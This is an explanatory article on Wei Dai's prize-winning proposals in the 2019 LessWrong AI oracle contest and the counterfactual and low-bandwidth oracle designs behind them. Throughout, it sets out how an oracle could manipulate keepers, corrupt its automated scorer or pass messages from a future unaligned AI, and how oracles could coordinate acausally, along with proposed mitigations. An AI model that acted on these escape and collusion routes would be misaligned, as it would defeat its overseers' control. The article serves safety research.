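# Wei Dai's Counterfactual Oracle Proposals in the 2019 LessWrong AI Oracle Contest

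## Oracle AI and the rules of the 2019 contest

In AI safety research, an oracle is an AI that acts on the world only by answering questions. The idea appeals to people who want a very capable machine's knowledge without giving it any power to act. In the summer of 2019 Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and a research associate of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), offered $1,000 for good questions to put to such a system. People entered the contest by commenting on a post on LessWrong, a forum that has long discussed the risks of AI. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who often wrote there, entered several proposals that involved asking the oracle to predict what people would have written or decided had they never seen its answer. In June 2020 Armstrong announced in *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest* that these entries had won one of the two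 main prizes.

Armstrong (2019), in *Contest*, defined a good question as one that is both safe and useful, meaning that it gets information out of the oracle without adding to the risk.

### How an answer can do harm

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) assumes that the box around the oracle is perfect, so that only answers leave it, but points out that people still read those answers and act on them. A sufficiently knowledgeable oracle might trick, bribe or blackmail its keepers into giving it more control, or give answers whose side effects lead to its release. The paper mentions informal role-playing games in which one person played the oracle and another the supervisor, and the "oracle" talked its way out surprisingly often. Nobody knows how capable such systems could become or how careful their users would be, so Armstrong and O'Rourke assume the worst case, in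 which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and at least one of its possible outputs leads to escape and to the highest possible reward. An oracle that maximises reward will give that output, whatever the question was.

An oracle can also cause a problem without escaping. Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrate this with a toy market in which investors and customers listen to the oracle. A company's profit equals 70% of what it would have been without a forecast, plus 60% of the profit the oracle forecasts. If a company would have made 6 without a forecast and the oracle forecasts 6, the company makes 7.8, so the forecast is wrong. The only correct forecast is 10.5, because 70% of 6 (4.2) plus 60% of 10.5 (6.3) is 10.5. This is a self-confirming prediction, one that comes true because people read it and act on it.

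In the toy market the effect is harmless, and there is only one self-confirming prediction. A real market might have several, and scoring an oracle on accuracy gives it no reason to pick the one people would prefer. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* raises the more general worry that an oracle scored on accuracy has an incentive to make the world more predictable, and that its attempts to do so can be dangerous even if they never settle on a self-confirming prediction. The paper gives the example of a highly trusted oracle that forecasts the stock market. If it forecasts a crash, the resulting selling may well cause one, and a crash that everybody has been told to expect could be easier to predict correctly than an ordinary month of trading.

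### One run of the counterfactual oracle

Switching the oracle off before anyone reads its answer would remove its motive to manipulate people, but, as Armstrong and O'Rourke observe, it would also remove any motive to give a useful answer. Armstrong's *Three Oracle designs*, from July 2016, was a first draft of a way to remove the first motive and keep the second. The later contest centred on the counterfactual oracle, which receives a score only in the runs where no human sees its answer.

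Armstrong posted a sample entry for it, as a model of format and explicitly not of quality. It asks for Google's stock price one month ahead. With some invented figures, a run goes like this:

1. The programmers ask what the price will be in a month if nobody sees the oracle's answer.
2. The oracle writes down a number, say $1,200, which stays sealed.
3. A random device decides whether an erasure takes place. An erasure is the event that hides the answer from people so that the run can be scored. Its probability is small, say one in a hundred.
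4. If there is no erasure, the programmers shut the oracle down at once and give it no score. Only then do they open the answer and read $1,200.
5. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the number. The programmers wait out the month without putting the question again to this oracle or to any other. An automated system then looks up the actual price, say $1,150, and charges the oracle the squared difference, 2,500.

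The whole run, from question to score, is an episode, and the design requires that the oracle care about nothing beyond it. (In the language of machine learning, an erasure marks the run as one to train on.)

Write *a* for the answer, *Y* for the outcome and *d* for the measure of distance between them, and let *E* be 1 if an erasure takes place and 0 if it does not. The oracle's loss, which it tries to keep low, is

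loss = *E* × *d*(*a*, *Y*).

In the Google example *d*(*a*, *Y*) is (*a* − *Y*)². Let *p* be the probability of erasure, and let *m* and *v* be the mean and the variance of the price in the worlds where an erasure has taken place. Then

expected loss = *p* × [*v* + (*a* − *m*)²].

Nobody reads *a* in those worlds, so the choice of *a* changes neither *m* nor *v*. The oracle can lower its loss only by bringing *a* close to *m*, which means giving its honest estimate. Writing a threat or a bribe in place of the number would not lower the loss. People would read the message in the other ninety-nine runs out of a hundred and might do as it asks, but *E* is 0 in those runs, so the loss is zero whatever they do.

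With an ordinary oracle, people read and score every answer. Its expected loss is *v*(*a*) + (*a* − *m*(*a*))², where the price's variance *v*(*a*) and mean *m*(*a*) depend on the oracle's answer *a*. The oracle can lower the first term with an answer that makes the price steadier, and the second with an answer that moves the price towards the prediction. Both dangers from the last section appear in this formula, and the erasure removes them.

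Armstrong and O'Rourke express this as a reward, *R* = *I*<sub>E</sub> × *S*(*F*, *o*), where *I*<sub>E</sub> is the erasure indicator, *F* the quantity in question and *o* the oracle's output. They require *S* to be a proper scoring rule, usually negative squared error, so that its expected value is highest when the forecaster reports the true expectation. They also allow several questions under a single erasure, with their scores added together, so there is no built-in limit on how much text such an oracle can produce.

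The argument depends on some conditions. The oracle must be unable to influence the random draw, because it is not penalized in a run without an erasure and would do best to prevent erasures altogether if it could. The automated checker must be hard to fool, because it alone reads the answer when an erasure takes place, and the oracle could gain by giving an answer that corrupted it. The ban on asking again is needed because, if the programmers responded to an erasure by consulting a second oracle, the first would be predicting a world in which people have read the second one's answer. The second oracle would then reintroduce the influence that the design was meant to exclude.

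### The low-bandwidth oracle

Armstrong's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, lets people read every answer but restricts the oracle to a short fixed list of answers. In the extreme case the list contains only yes and no, and either answer seems unlikely to persuade anyone to release the oracle. For longer lists, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest estimating the length of the shortest message that could do harm and keeping answers shorter than that.

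Armstrong's sample entry gives the oracle a list of a thousand companies and asks which will rise most in value. The loss is the rank that the chosen company achieves. The answer carries about ten bits, which leaves little room for persuasion. It can still be self-confirming, because the programmers mean to invest in the company that the oracle names. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions where publishing an answer does not change which answer is best. They consider the worst questions to be those where the oracle can make an unlikely outcome likely by naming it.

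Users also cannot get around the limit by splitting a question up. Suppose five bits are safe, but the question has 1,024 possible answers and so needs ten. Users could ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five. Unless they can check the first half before they ask for the second, each oracle can supply half of a dangerous message, and the two halves together may cause harm that neither could cause alone.

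### Prizes, deadline and a later edit

The $1,000 was split into three parts: $350 for the best question to a counterfactual oracle, $350 for the best question to a low-bandwidth oracle, and $300 for Armstrong to distribute among the other entries, mainly for interesting ideas that did not quite work. Entrants posted each submission as a separate comment, stated which oracle design it was for, and could enter as often as they liked. The contest closed when 31 August 2019 had ended in every time zone.

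It is less clear when the contest opened. The post on the AI Alignment Forum, a sister site of LessWrong, is dated 31 July 2019. But Rohin Shah's *How arguments for AI risk have changed over time* (2019), an issue of a newsletter on alignment research, already listed the contest among its news on 8 July. So the contest had opened by 8 July, and the date on the post is probably that of a later republication. MIRI's *August 2019 Newsletter* (2019) repeated the offer on 6 August.

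Some early entries led Armstrong to add a rule requiring each entrant to specify the length of the episode and how to calculate the outcome. The oracle would run once per episode, generally with no other oracle working on the same problem, and it had to receive its score by the end of the episode, even if the score was only an estimate. This excluded many questions that sound attractive. One participant wanted to ask what is good, and was told that such a question needs some method by which the AI's answer can be graded. Another proposed asking for a list of the questions most worth asking, and someone asked in reply how you would reward a counterfactual oracle for a list you never see. A week before the deadline, in *Under a week left to win $1,000! By questioning Oracle AIs*, Armstrong (2019) complained that some entrants had clearly not understood the designs, and reminded them that every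 question needs an automated way of checking the answer. Wei Dai replied that future contests could give some of the money to people who find flaws in the entries, and Armstrong liked the idea.

When asked, Armstrong told entrants to assume either that the oracle pursues the objective its designers intended or that it doesn't, depending on what their suggestion was for. The ideal entry would combine a huge benefit with complete safety on minimal assumptions, but he expected real entries to trade some of these qualities for others.

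### What the safety costs

Users of either design give up most of what makes a question-answering machine attractive. They cannot ask whatever they like or clarify a question by discussing it with the oracle. With the counterfactual oracle, they must also find the answer themselves whenever an erasure occurs. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment works. Users must be prepared to test the treatment in that case, because otherwise there is nothing to score the answer against and the oracle has no incentive to get it right.

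In *Contest*, Armstrong gives the example of a funder who has a million candidate AI safety projects and cannot tell which are any good. The funder asks the low-bandwidth oracle which team to support, picks a second team at random, funds both for a year and rewards the oracle if its team does better. The scheme's weak point is the judging, because people who know which option the oracle picked may be swayed by it, and the oracle would take this into account when picking. One entrant noticed this problem while proposing a similar scheme for choosing experiments, and suggested having a computer program hide the rankings until independent experts had given theirs.

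With the counterfactual oracle, the funder commits in advance to choosing two teams at random, supporting both for a year and comparing them if an erasure hides the oracle's answer. The funder then asks the oracle which team it would expect to beat its rival most consistently. This keeps the oracle's influence out of the comparison, but the more candidates there are, the less likely a random draw is to include the team that the oracle named. Among a million teams, it almost never will. This would not matter for an oracle that already maximises its expected score, but one that had to learn from its scored runs would learn very slowly.

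Armstrong warned that the oracle's answer might mean nothing real to the people who read it, since it describes a world they do not live in. The toy market shows how far off the answer can be. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 invented companies, and let it learn only from the runs with an erasure. Its error fell to zero in those runs but never went away in the runs where the market saw the forecast, however long the training lasted. For the company that would have made 6 without a published forecast, a perfect counterfactual oracle predicts 6, but the company makes 7.8 once the public reads the prediction.

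An oracle that predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer is of little use for share prices, because a trader wants to know what the price will be. This limitation matters much less for information that stays useful when people read it. A proof that mathematicians would have found next year, had nobody read the oracle's answer, is just as valid if they read it today. Wei Dai's entries ask for things of roughly this kind, beginning with posts on a research forum.

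## What Wei Dai proposed, and what won

Wei Dai posted eleven entries as comments on *Contest*, six of them for the counterfactual oracle. The main one asks the oracle to predict the *n* best posts that will appear on the Alignment Forum during some future period if nobody sees its answer. Posts are ranked by karma, the score they get from readers' votes. If an erasure happens, a machine learning model rates how similar the predicted posts are to the real top posts, and a higher rating gives the oracle a higher reward.

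Wei Dai thought that this could speed up AI safety research considerably, and that it was safe because the oracle would only show people posts similar to what they would have written themselves. In a follow-up comment, Wei Dai pointed out that the idea was not very new. Paul Christiano and others had already written about human imitation, or training a system to output what a person would have said or done. Wei Dai asked whether this counted against the entry, and Armstrong replied by encouraging more submissions.

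### A three-month window

To illustrate the entry with invented numbers, suppose the chance of an erasure is 1%, the period is three months and *n* is ten. On 1 January the programmers ask for the ten best posts of January to March, and the oracle writes out ten posts in full.

In about 99 runs out of 100, no erasure happens and the programmers open the answer. The forum's researchers then have ten posts on 1 January much like the ones they would have finished by the end of March, and they can spend those three months on the work that comes next.

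In the remaining run, nobody reads the ten posts. The researchers work through the quarter without them and write their own. Posts from late March need time to collect votes, so the automated system might wait until the end of April to pick the top ten and compare them with the prediction. The episode would then last four months.

The researchers must actually do this work after an erasure. If they planned to take the quarter off instead, an oracle that knew this would predict an almost empty forum in all 100 runs, because it writes its answer before the random draw. The 99 predictions that people get to read would then be of little use. At four runs a year, an erasure would happen about once every 25 years.

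The oracle provides posts early, but they are not much better than what people would have written. If the oracle could produce a proof that no researcher would find for fifty years, including it would lower the score, since no real post from that quarter would resemble it. Another participant in *Contest* made the same point with a simpler case, an essay on how important coffee is to the American economy. After an erasure, an expert writes the best essay possible, and the oracle's score depends on how similar its own essay is. The participant said this gives only human levels of performance.

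Users could raise that level by arranging for people to do better work after an erasure. Someone in the thread suggested buying "erasure insurance" for a different purpose, to pay for defences against an attack on the oracle. If the chance of erasure is 1%, a fairly priced premium of $10,000 per run buys a payout of $1 million. If the forum committed to spending the payout on hiring researchers for the quarter, the oracle would predict the posts of a much better staffed forum, but the forum would have to hire them only after an erasure.

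### The similarity score

When an oracle predicts a share price and is scored by squared error, it does best by honestly reporting its average estimate. Scoring texts by similarity gives no such guarantee. If *A* is the predicted list, *Y* the real one and *s* the similarity model's score, the oracle picks the *A* with the highest average *s*(*A*, *Y*) over the worlds where an erasure has taken place, and that *A* may be a text that nobody would have written.

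Suppose the oracle gives a 60% chance that the top post will be about one topic and a 40% chance that it will be about another. A focused post on the more likely topic scores 0.8 if the guess is right and 0.1 if it is wrong, so its expected score is 0.52. A vague survey of both topics scores 0.6 either way, so the oracle writes the survey, though a researcher would probably get more out of the focused post.

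*PRESCIENCE* (Ajith, Singh and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how such a score behaves in practice. In the experiment, language models predicted the titles and abstracts of AI papers that appeared between October 2024 and September 2025. The models saw the titles and abstracts of the earlier works that most influenced each paper. Another language model graded the similarity between prediction and paper from 1 to 10, and its grades agreed with expert rankings about as well as the experts agreed with one another.

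A paraphrase of the real abstract scored 10.00, and a random paper from the same field scored 1.27. The best system, a GPT-5 agent with access to the earlier literature, averaged 5.86. An abstract picked at random from the works that had influenced the paper scored 4.31 without predicting anything, which shows how much of this kind of score can come from being on the right topic. The models date from 2025 and stronger ones have appeared since, so the best score has probably risen, but the 4.31 doesn't depend on the models being tested.

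Wei Dai was more worried that the oracle might attack the similarity model. Machine learning models often give very high scores to inputs that look like nonsense to a person, and a capable oracle might well find one that scores higher than an honest prediction. Since the oracle writes its answer before the draw, people would get the same text in the other 99 runs, and the scheme would produce gibberish or something worse.

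Wei Dai suggested falling back on a simpler measure of similarity if the model turned out to be insecure. The obvious candidates count shared words, and Ajith and colleagues also tried one of these. It finds the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order and divides its length by the length of the prediction. GPT-5's predictions scored 0.11 on this measure, while abstracts of random papers from the same field scored 0.13, even though the language-model judge considered the predictions much closer. A simpler measure may be harder to attack, but an oracle rewarded by this one would have more reason to match the forum's phrasing than its ideas.

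### No second question after an erasure

After an erasure, the researchers go three months without the ten posts. The design forbids them to start a second oracle to replace the posts, because the forum used to score the first oracle would then almost certainly have read the second oracle's ten posts. The first oracle's output would therefore describe such a forum in every run.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's toy market shows how large the effect can be. Take the company that makes 6 without a forecast, and suppose the programmers would ask once more after an erasure and then stop. Nobody would ask again after the second oracle, so it answers 6. When the first oracle's answer is hidden, there is a 99% chance that the public reads the 6 and the company makes 7.8, and a 1% chance that the public reads nothing and the company makes 6. The first oracle's best answer is therefore about 7.78. If the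 programmers would ask up to twice more, it becomes about 8.86. If they would keep asking until they got an answer, and all the oracles answer alike, the only correct answer is 10.5, which is the self-confirming prediction that the erasure was supposed to exclude.

Forum posts could be even more vulnerable than profits. If researchers tended to publish whatever an oracle had predicted, almost any list of posts would come true once they read it. A promise not to ask again is also not enough by itself, because the oracle predicts what people will do. If it predicts that they will break the promise after a month, its answer will describe a forum where they have broken it.

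The ban applies only after an erasure. Otherwise, Armstrong and O'Rourke allow users to start another oracle at once. On 1 January the forum could read its ten posts and then ask for the ten best posts of the next three months, given what everyone has just read. Four such steps would produce roughly a year's worth of posts in a day, with a 96% chance that no erasure interrupts them. But each step builds on the errors of the one before. When Ajith and colleagues had models generate twelve months of papers in this cumulative way, the papers were less diverse and less novel than those people wrote in the same period.

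### Newspapers, crimes and phishing

"Plagiarize the future" extends the main entry to any publication. Users ask for the articles that a newspaper, journal or blog will print, and can use them to advance a field of research, make money or prepare for disasters. The design suits disasters well because users who hope to prevent one want to know what will happen without a warning.

Wei Dai noticed that the oracle can't usefully predict a disaster that would disable it or the system that scores it. If there is a 20% chance of a war that would destroy the scoring system, no answer earns anything in the worlds where that war happens. The oracle therefore bases its newspaper on the other 80%, and people read a reassuring front page.

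The same gap affects "Pre-crime", in which the counterfactual oracle predicts future crimes so that the police can prevent them, and its predictions are scored against a database of the crimes that took place. A participant in *Contest* suggested initially giving the oracle the reward it would deserve if someone attacked it, then correcting the reward if no attack came. Wei Dai replied that this might work for an oracle programmed directly to care about its reward, but that an oracle that learned from its scored runs would still learn never to predict a successful attack, because no such prediction is ever scored. The exchange did produce a partial remedy, which relies on the fact that few attacks are certain to succeed and that scoring continues when one fails. The oracle would then predict a failed attack, which people should read as a warning of one that may well succeed.

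In "Hacking/phishing assistant", the oracle predicts how a person or a machine will respond to a given message. After an erasure, the users actually send the message. Wei Dai considered this safer than training an AI by trial and error to break into systems, because people write the messages and can avoid those with bad side effects, such as code that copies itself.

### A committee that acts through predictions

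"Superintelligent Agents" goes furthest of the proposals. The oracle predicts what a committee of people would recommend doing next, and the users, or machines connected to the oracle, then do it. After an erasure, the committee has to meet and decide. Otherwise, the predicted decisions take effect without a meeting, so the system can act much faster than a committee could.

The committee's recommendation may be to ask the oracle something else, and this lets it build more complicated agents. Wei Dai described one:

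1. The oracle predicts that the committee would want to know what happens if the next action is *X*.
2. The users put that question. If an erasure takes place, they actually do *X*, and the committee describes the consequences or, as Wei Dai later preferred, gives them a numerical score.
3. They repeat this for a number of other actions.
4. They ask what the committee would recommend if it knew all these predicted consequences. If an erasure takes place, the committee members read the earlier predictions and choose.

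Wei Dai called the result a kind of quantilizer. A quantilizer is an agent that ranks a pool of actions a person might plausibly choose and picks at random from the top few per cent. The aim is to do better than a typical person while avoiding the extreme plans that an unrestricted search for the best action might find.

Suppose the committee picks the best of twenty actions drawn at random from the kind people propose. This is roughly the same as picking from the top 5%, and it makes any given action at most twenty times as likely as in the original pool. If one human proposal in a million would be catastrophic, the risk per decision is at most one in 50,000.

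The problem is in the second step. With a 1% chance of erasure per question, there is an 18% chance that at least one of the twenty questions ends in an erasure. The users must then carry out the action they asked about, so they can't honestly ask about an action they would never take. Connecting the oracle directly to machinery also removes the person who might have refused to act on a strange answer. Wei Dai pointed out this difference when comparing the entry with one by the participant cousin_it, in which the oracle predicts a message its users would send to their past selves.

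"Debate prep" also uses a series of predictions. The oracle predicts the transcript or recording of a coming debate, and a candidate studies it to prepare. That prediction describes a debate in which the candidate hasn't read it, so the users ask for a new one that takes the preparation into account. They repeat this until the candidate consistently wins the predicted debates or an erasure occurs. Because they stop at the first erasure, they never break the rule against asking again after one. With a 1% chance of erasure per round, ten rounds have about a one in ten chance of being cut short, in which case the candidate enters the debate with the preparation done so far.

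### Entries for the low-bandwidth oracle

In Wei Dai's other five entries, the low-bandwidth oracle points to something that people then check. In "Bug Finder", it names a place in a program and a type of bug, and experts search there. In "Overlooked Comment", it picks the most underrated comment on a forum, and judges rate that comment and some random ones without knowing which is which. In "Evacuation!", it names the neighbourhoods to clear before a natural disaster, and its reward depends on the actual costs and benefits. In "Pre-Crime 2", it gives coordinates and a place to look, such as a basement or a browser history, where the police will find evidence of the most serious crime under way or in preparation. If they find enough, they search more thoroughly, and the reward depends on how serious the crime is. Wei Dai wrote that this could be used to run a "minimally intrusive police state",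 perhaps to reduce the risk of human extinction.

The "Consequentialist" proposal more or less includes the rest. People list possible courses of action, the oracle picks one, and judges later decide how well it went.

### The awards

Armstrong published *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest* on 17 June 2020. Wei Dai won the $350 prize for the counterfactual oracle. Armstrong wrote that the best suggestions used the oracle to automate or speed up difficult human work, by predicting what people would have achieved had they done it, and that Wei Dai's were the most useful of these.

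The award is "for any one of these posts", which Armstrong doesn't name. The stated reason best fits the entry on Alignment Forum posts and "Plagiarize the future", which generalises it. Armstrong also praised an "interesting iterated Oracle idea" of Wei Dai's. This is probably "Debate prep", the only entry in which users repeatedly ask the same question. "Superintelligent Agents" is also possible, since it too passes the output of one query to the next.

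Wei Dai won a share of the $350 prize for the low-bandwidth oracle by proposing to use it to predict crime. The other winner was William_S, whose "Plan Criticism" starts with a plan for building a safe AI and a human-written list of possible lines of thought about what might be wrong with the plan. The oracle picks one line of thought, and the users pick another at random and spend a fixed time thinking about both. The oracle gets a reward if the users judge its choice more useful than the random one. It never writes criticism itself, so it has little room to mislead them.

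Armstrong divided the remaining $300 among five people. Gurkenglas received $25 for suggesting that an oracle could be used to measure how predictable history has been, which Armstrong found fascinating but had no idea how to make precise. Another $25 went to romeostevensit for a long outline of the types of question and the ways a question-answering system might go wrong. Evan Hubinger received $50 for an entry in which a person answers hard questions with the oracle's help, and Christiano received $50 for criticising it. The largest share, $150, went to cousin_it for pointing out that if the periods that oracles predict overlap, a future unaligned AI could use them to pass messages back to the present.

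## The objection that an unaligned AI could write the predicted text

Wei Dai's main entry is safe only if people write the posts that the oracle predicts. In *Contest*, Chris Leong asked what would happen if another AI wrote some of those posts to manipulate their readers. An oracle rewarded for similarity is rewarded as much for reproducing a manipulative post as for reproducing an honest one. The erasure doesn't help, because it removes only the oracle's own incentive to manipulate people.

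Wei Dai replied that if users thought an unaligned AI might realistically write the text during the period in question, they could ask the oracle to predict text from a more secure forum, such as a private one inside an AI safety team. This would keep out an AI posting under a false name, but would do much less to stop one that had won over a team member or broken into the team's computers. It would also give the oracle fewer authors to draw on.

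### How a message could reach the present

cousin_it turned the worry into a general argument against all oracles that give long answers, and later received $150 for it. It grew out of cousin_it's own entry about messages to past selves. Applied to the forum posts, the argument goes like this:

1. On 1 January the oracle writes down ten posts. It is predicting a quarter in which an erasure has taken place and nobody has read them.
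2. In February of that quarter, somebody builds an unaligned AI.
3. The AI knows that an oracle was predicting the forum. It publishes a post that would persuade readers in January to build an AI like itself at once.
4. The oracle foresees the post and includes it in its answer.
5. In 99 runs out of 100 there is no erasure, so the researchers read the post on 1 January, before anyone has built the AI.

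The fourth step depends on what the oracle expects and how it chooses its answer. An oracle that gave the February AI only a 1% chance would normally leave out the AI's post, because human-written posts would score better in the other 99% of cases. The danger comes from an oracle, even an honest one, that foresees the AI when its users do not, or that draws its answer at random from the futures it considers possible.

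cousin_it thought the problem especially bad if the people trying to build a safe AI come to depend on oracles. Predictions come from the world where the oracle is silent, and in that world the safety researchers have just lost their main tool. Erasure insurance could make up for some of this.

Wei Dai did not see at first how general Leong's point was, but came to think that it also affected human imitation and systems built from such predictions, including quantilizers. Even the low-bandwidth oracle has a milder version of the problem. In Wei Dai's "Consequentialist" entry, if one of the listed actions would stop an unaligned AI and another would let that AI win and give the oracle the maximum reward, the oracle does best by picking the second.

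### A chain of overlapping windows

So far the message has travelled back at most three months, because the January oracle predicts nothing after March. But suppose another group consults its own oracle in March about the posts of March to May. In the world that the January oracle predicts, people read that March answer. If an unaligned AI arises in May, it can put a message in the March answer, and readers may then build an AI in March. That AI can write a post that the January oracle predicts. With enough overlapping windows, according to cousin_it, messages could travel back from decades ahead.

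Chaining windows together could increase the risk. Suppose, for illustration, that each three-month window has a 1% chance of containing an unaligned AI that the oracle foresees, and that 30 windows overlap just enough to form a chain. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one window contains such an AI is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%, compared with 1% for a single window. The January answer could then carry a message from any point in the next seven years or so.

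The 26% is an upper estimate. It assumes that the message gets through every link, which requires each group of readers to build an AI soon enough for it to write the next message before the earlier window closes. It also assumes that the risks in the windows are independent. If some fact about AI that the users don't know makes the windows either all dangerous or all harmless, linking them adds nothing to the 1%.

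cousin_it first considered allowing only short-range oracles and never using one inside the window of another. This would need worldwide coordination, and it protects only the past: people today are safe only if people later keep to the rule. They would be tempted to use longer or overlapping windows to gain power. cousin_it concluded that oracles with long answers "are dangerous and shouldn't be used".

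### What the AI would have to give up

Wei Dai replied that the attack works against a counterfactual oracle only if the AI is willing to sacrifice something in its own world to take over a different one. The AI exists in the world where the erasure happened, but people read its message only in the world where no erasure happened.

The choice resembles a puzzle that Vladimir Nesov (2009) set out in *Counterfactual Mugging*. Omega, a perfectly reliable predictor, tosses a fair coin, which lands tails, and asks you for $100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would pay on tails. Paying now gets you nothing, because the coin has already landed. Before the toss, however, being someone who pays had an expected value of $4,950, which is half of $10,000 minus half of $100.

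According to LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, an agent that follows causal decision theory keeps the $100, since it considers only what its action can cause. An agent that follows updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai had proposed, pays the $100 because it chooses the policy that looked best before it learned how the coin had landed.

An updateless AI would find the oracle a much better bet than Nesov's coin. If the chance of an erasure is 1%, the AI loses something by sending the message in one case out of 100 and may gain in the other 99. Judged before the draw, the message is worth sending if a successful takeover would gain the AI more than 1/99 of that loss. A capable AI loses almost nothing by writing a few forum posts.

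Wei Dai's condition therefore protects people only from AIs that don't reason in this way, and nobody knows how a future AI would reason. It also covers only messages intended for the other world. An AI might write persuasive posts to get more power in its own world, without considering the oracle, and an accurate oracle would still show those posts to people in the present.

Wei Dai also found cousin_it's ban "too categorical", since such oracles might still be the best option in some circumstances, depending on the probabilities. cousin_it agreed with both of Wei Dai's points. For example, if the chance of disaster from unaligned AI were 20% without the oracles, and the research they provided halved it but added a 3% risk from planted messages, using them would lower the total to about 13%. However, the two risks tend to rise together, because people need the research most when an unaligned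 AI is likely, which is also when the predicted posts are least trustworthy.

### Pausing after an erasure

A discussion with another participant in *Contest* led cousin_it to a much less restrictive rule than a ban. Whenever an oracle with a window of *N* days has an erasure, everyone stops using oracles for *N* days, but otherwise they can use them as often as they like.

This works because the oracle predicts only worlds where an erasure has happened. If everyone follows the rule, nobody in the January oracle's predicted quarter reads a March answer, so nothing links January to May. The contest's existing ban on repeating a question would not have prevented that link, because the March oracle might belong to another group or answer a different question. With a 1% chance of erasure, the pause would rarely be needed, and insurance could compensate the oracle's clients when it was.

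The pause doesn't change the first step, so an AI that arises in February can still reach readers in January. The other participant agreed that this was a fair concern, and cousin_it claimed only that the rule would stop the chain. Each new question also carries its own single-step risk. If that risk is 1% per question and the risks are independent, users who ask four questions in a row to get a year's worth of posts have about a 4% chance of receiving at least one planted message.

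The rule has to cover every oracle that matters, including those of competitors and governments. If the January oracle predicts that a competitor or government will keep using its oracle during the pause, its answer will describe a world where that happened, which restores the chain.

### Learning from the answer without reading it

Gurkenglas suggested limiting what people can learn from the oracle. After an erasure, people write a message to the past, and the oracle supplies a probability distribution over the messages they might write. Nobody reads these messages, but users draw, say, a hundred of them and have a computer program answer a question about the collection, such as how many sound panicked.

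The program adds random noise to its result. The method comes from differential privacy, a theory for answering questions about a database without revealing much about any one person in it. Suppose replacing one message can change the probability of any given result by at most 1%. If an unaligned AI wrote ten of the hundred messages, it could change that probability by at most about 10%, whatever it wrote.

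Wei Dai observed that this seemed to rule out all of Wei Dai's own entries. They are useful because they produce posts, articles and transcripts that people can read, and Gurkenglas conceded that applying the method to the full text would scramble it completely. The method leaves something closer to a low-bandwidth oracle. In a later example, users ask whether there is more than a 20% chance that people would report success with some line of research within a month. If an unaligned AI has a 1% chance of writing the report, it can change the answer only when the probability would otherwise be between about 19% and 20%. A team could use such answers to choose between projects, but it would have to do the research itself.

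### When the AI pays the oracle

In cousin_it's argument the oracle only passes a message on. Armstrong followed up with an analysis in which the oracle has a reason to help. After an erasure no person reads the answer, but an AI that has taken over could open the box and read it. It could then make the prediction come true, or simply give the oracle the highest reward, provided that the answer contained a message that would lead people to build an AI sooner. (If it kept control of the scoring, it could also affect what the oracle learned.)

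This breaks the assumption that the oracle's answer cannot affect the outcome after an erasure. In the Google share price example, the honest estimate is $1,200, with an expected loss of 2,500. Suppose that after an erasure there is a 1% chance that an AI takes over before the scoring, and that it cuts the loss to zero if it finds its message in the forecast. Moving the forecast by $5 to fit the message in adds 25 to the loss in the other 99% of cases, which raises the expected loss by 24.75. It also saves 2,500 in the 1% of cases where the AI takes over, which lowers the expected loss by 25, so the oracle does slightly better by including the message.

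A forecast that can vary by $5 in either direction, in one-cent steps, has about a thousand possible values. That is about ten bits of information, which is hardly enough to describe an AI. Ten forum posts can hold far more. Armstrong noted that only the AI has to accept the logic of counterfactual mugging. An oracle that reasons only about ordinary cause and effect can still find the deal attractive.

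Armstrong saw no clean solution, but suggested several ways to reduce the risk:

- An oracle could predict a world where an erasure hides its own answer and the answers of all other oracles in its window. This would break the chain, but somebody would need a complete list of those oracles.
- People could agree on one date that no oracle's window may cover. No message from after that date could then reach the oracles before it.
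- Windows could shrink to a few minutes, leaving an AI almost no time to take over and pay. This might do for share prices but would be useless for a quarter's research.
- The oracle could earn most of its reward early and lose all of it if people shut it down before the end. If the reward for each month of a year were half that of the month before, an AI that took over after six months would control only about 1.5% of the total.

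The last idea makes a bribe less attractive, but it doesn't help against an AI that just writes some of the posts, because an oracle that maximizes its reward for accuracy will predict those posts too.

Armstrong's analysis at first implied that the chain could only speed up an unaligned AI that was coming anyway. A second argument suggested that oracles could also bring about one that would not otherwise have been built. Suppose two oracles have separate erasures, and each writes into its answer the design of an AI that would reward the other. When an erasure hides the first oracle's answer, people may still read the second's and build the AI, which then rewards the first. The oracles need not communicate if each expects the other to reason as it does. Using a single oracle doesn't fully solve this, because it may not be sure it is the only one.

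### Language models that predict AI writing

In July 2020, about six weeks after the awards, forum members discussed what could go wrong if a future GPT model wrote Alignment Forum posts. One of them, John Maxwell, suggested that a model writing about AIs with hidden goals might start to simulate one halfway through. If it simulated one well enough, an unaligned AI could in effect write the text even if none existed in the real or predicted world.

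Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) examined this worry in detail in *Conditioning Predictive Models*. They asked how users could get valuable research from a language model that only predicts text by giving it the right text to continue. One of their examples, which is close to Wei Dai's entry, is to ask what will be on the Alignment Forum in 2050. Their main advice was to have the model predict people and avoid predicting other AIs.

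That was already difficult with the models of the time. GPT-3.5 wrote a short article on the future of AI and ended it with "This article was written by an AI writer." This is weak evidence, because OpenAI's further training might have made the model more likely to describe itself as an AI. Hubinger and colleagues also expected the problem to grow as AIs improved. In 1990 a brilliant game of chess almost certainly came from a person, but by 2022 a strong enough game almost certainly came from a machine.

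The same reasoning applies to research. Suppose a model assigns a 1 in 10,000 chance that people will publish a full solution to AI alignment within a year, and a 1 in 1,000 chance that a hidden unaligned AI exists and would publish a fake one. If users tell the model that a solution has appeared and ask for the text, it should assign a probability of about 91% that the AI wrote it. The model's imitation of such an AI can be dangerous even if the model isn't very intelligent.

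Wei Dai's main entry largely avoids this problem because it asks for the best posts of an ordinary quarter, whatever their quality, and doesn't require the oracle to explain an unlikely breakthrough. Asking for several quarters in a row is riskier. Hubinger and colleagues warned against feeding a model's output back into it, because a year of research that appears overnight is hard to explain without a powerful AI. They preferred many separate short predictions, but if each has an independent 1% chance of imitating a malign AI, users should expect about one such imitation in every hundred predictions.

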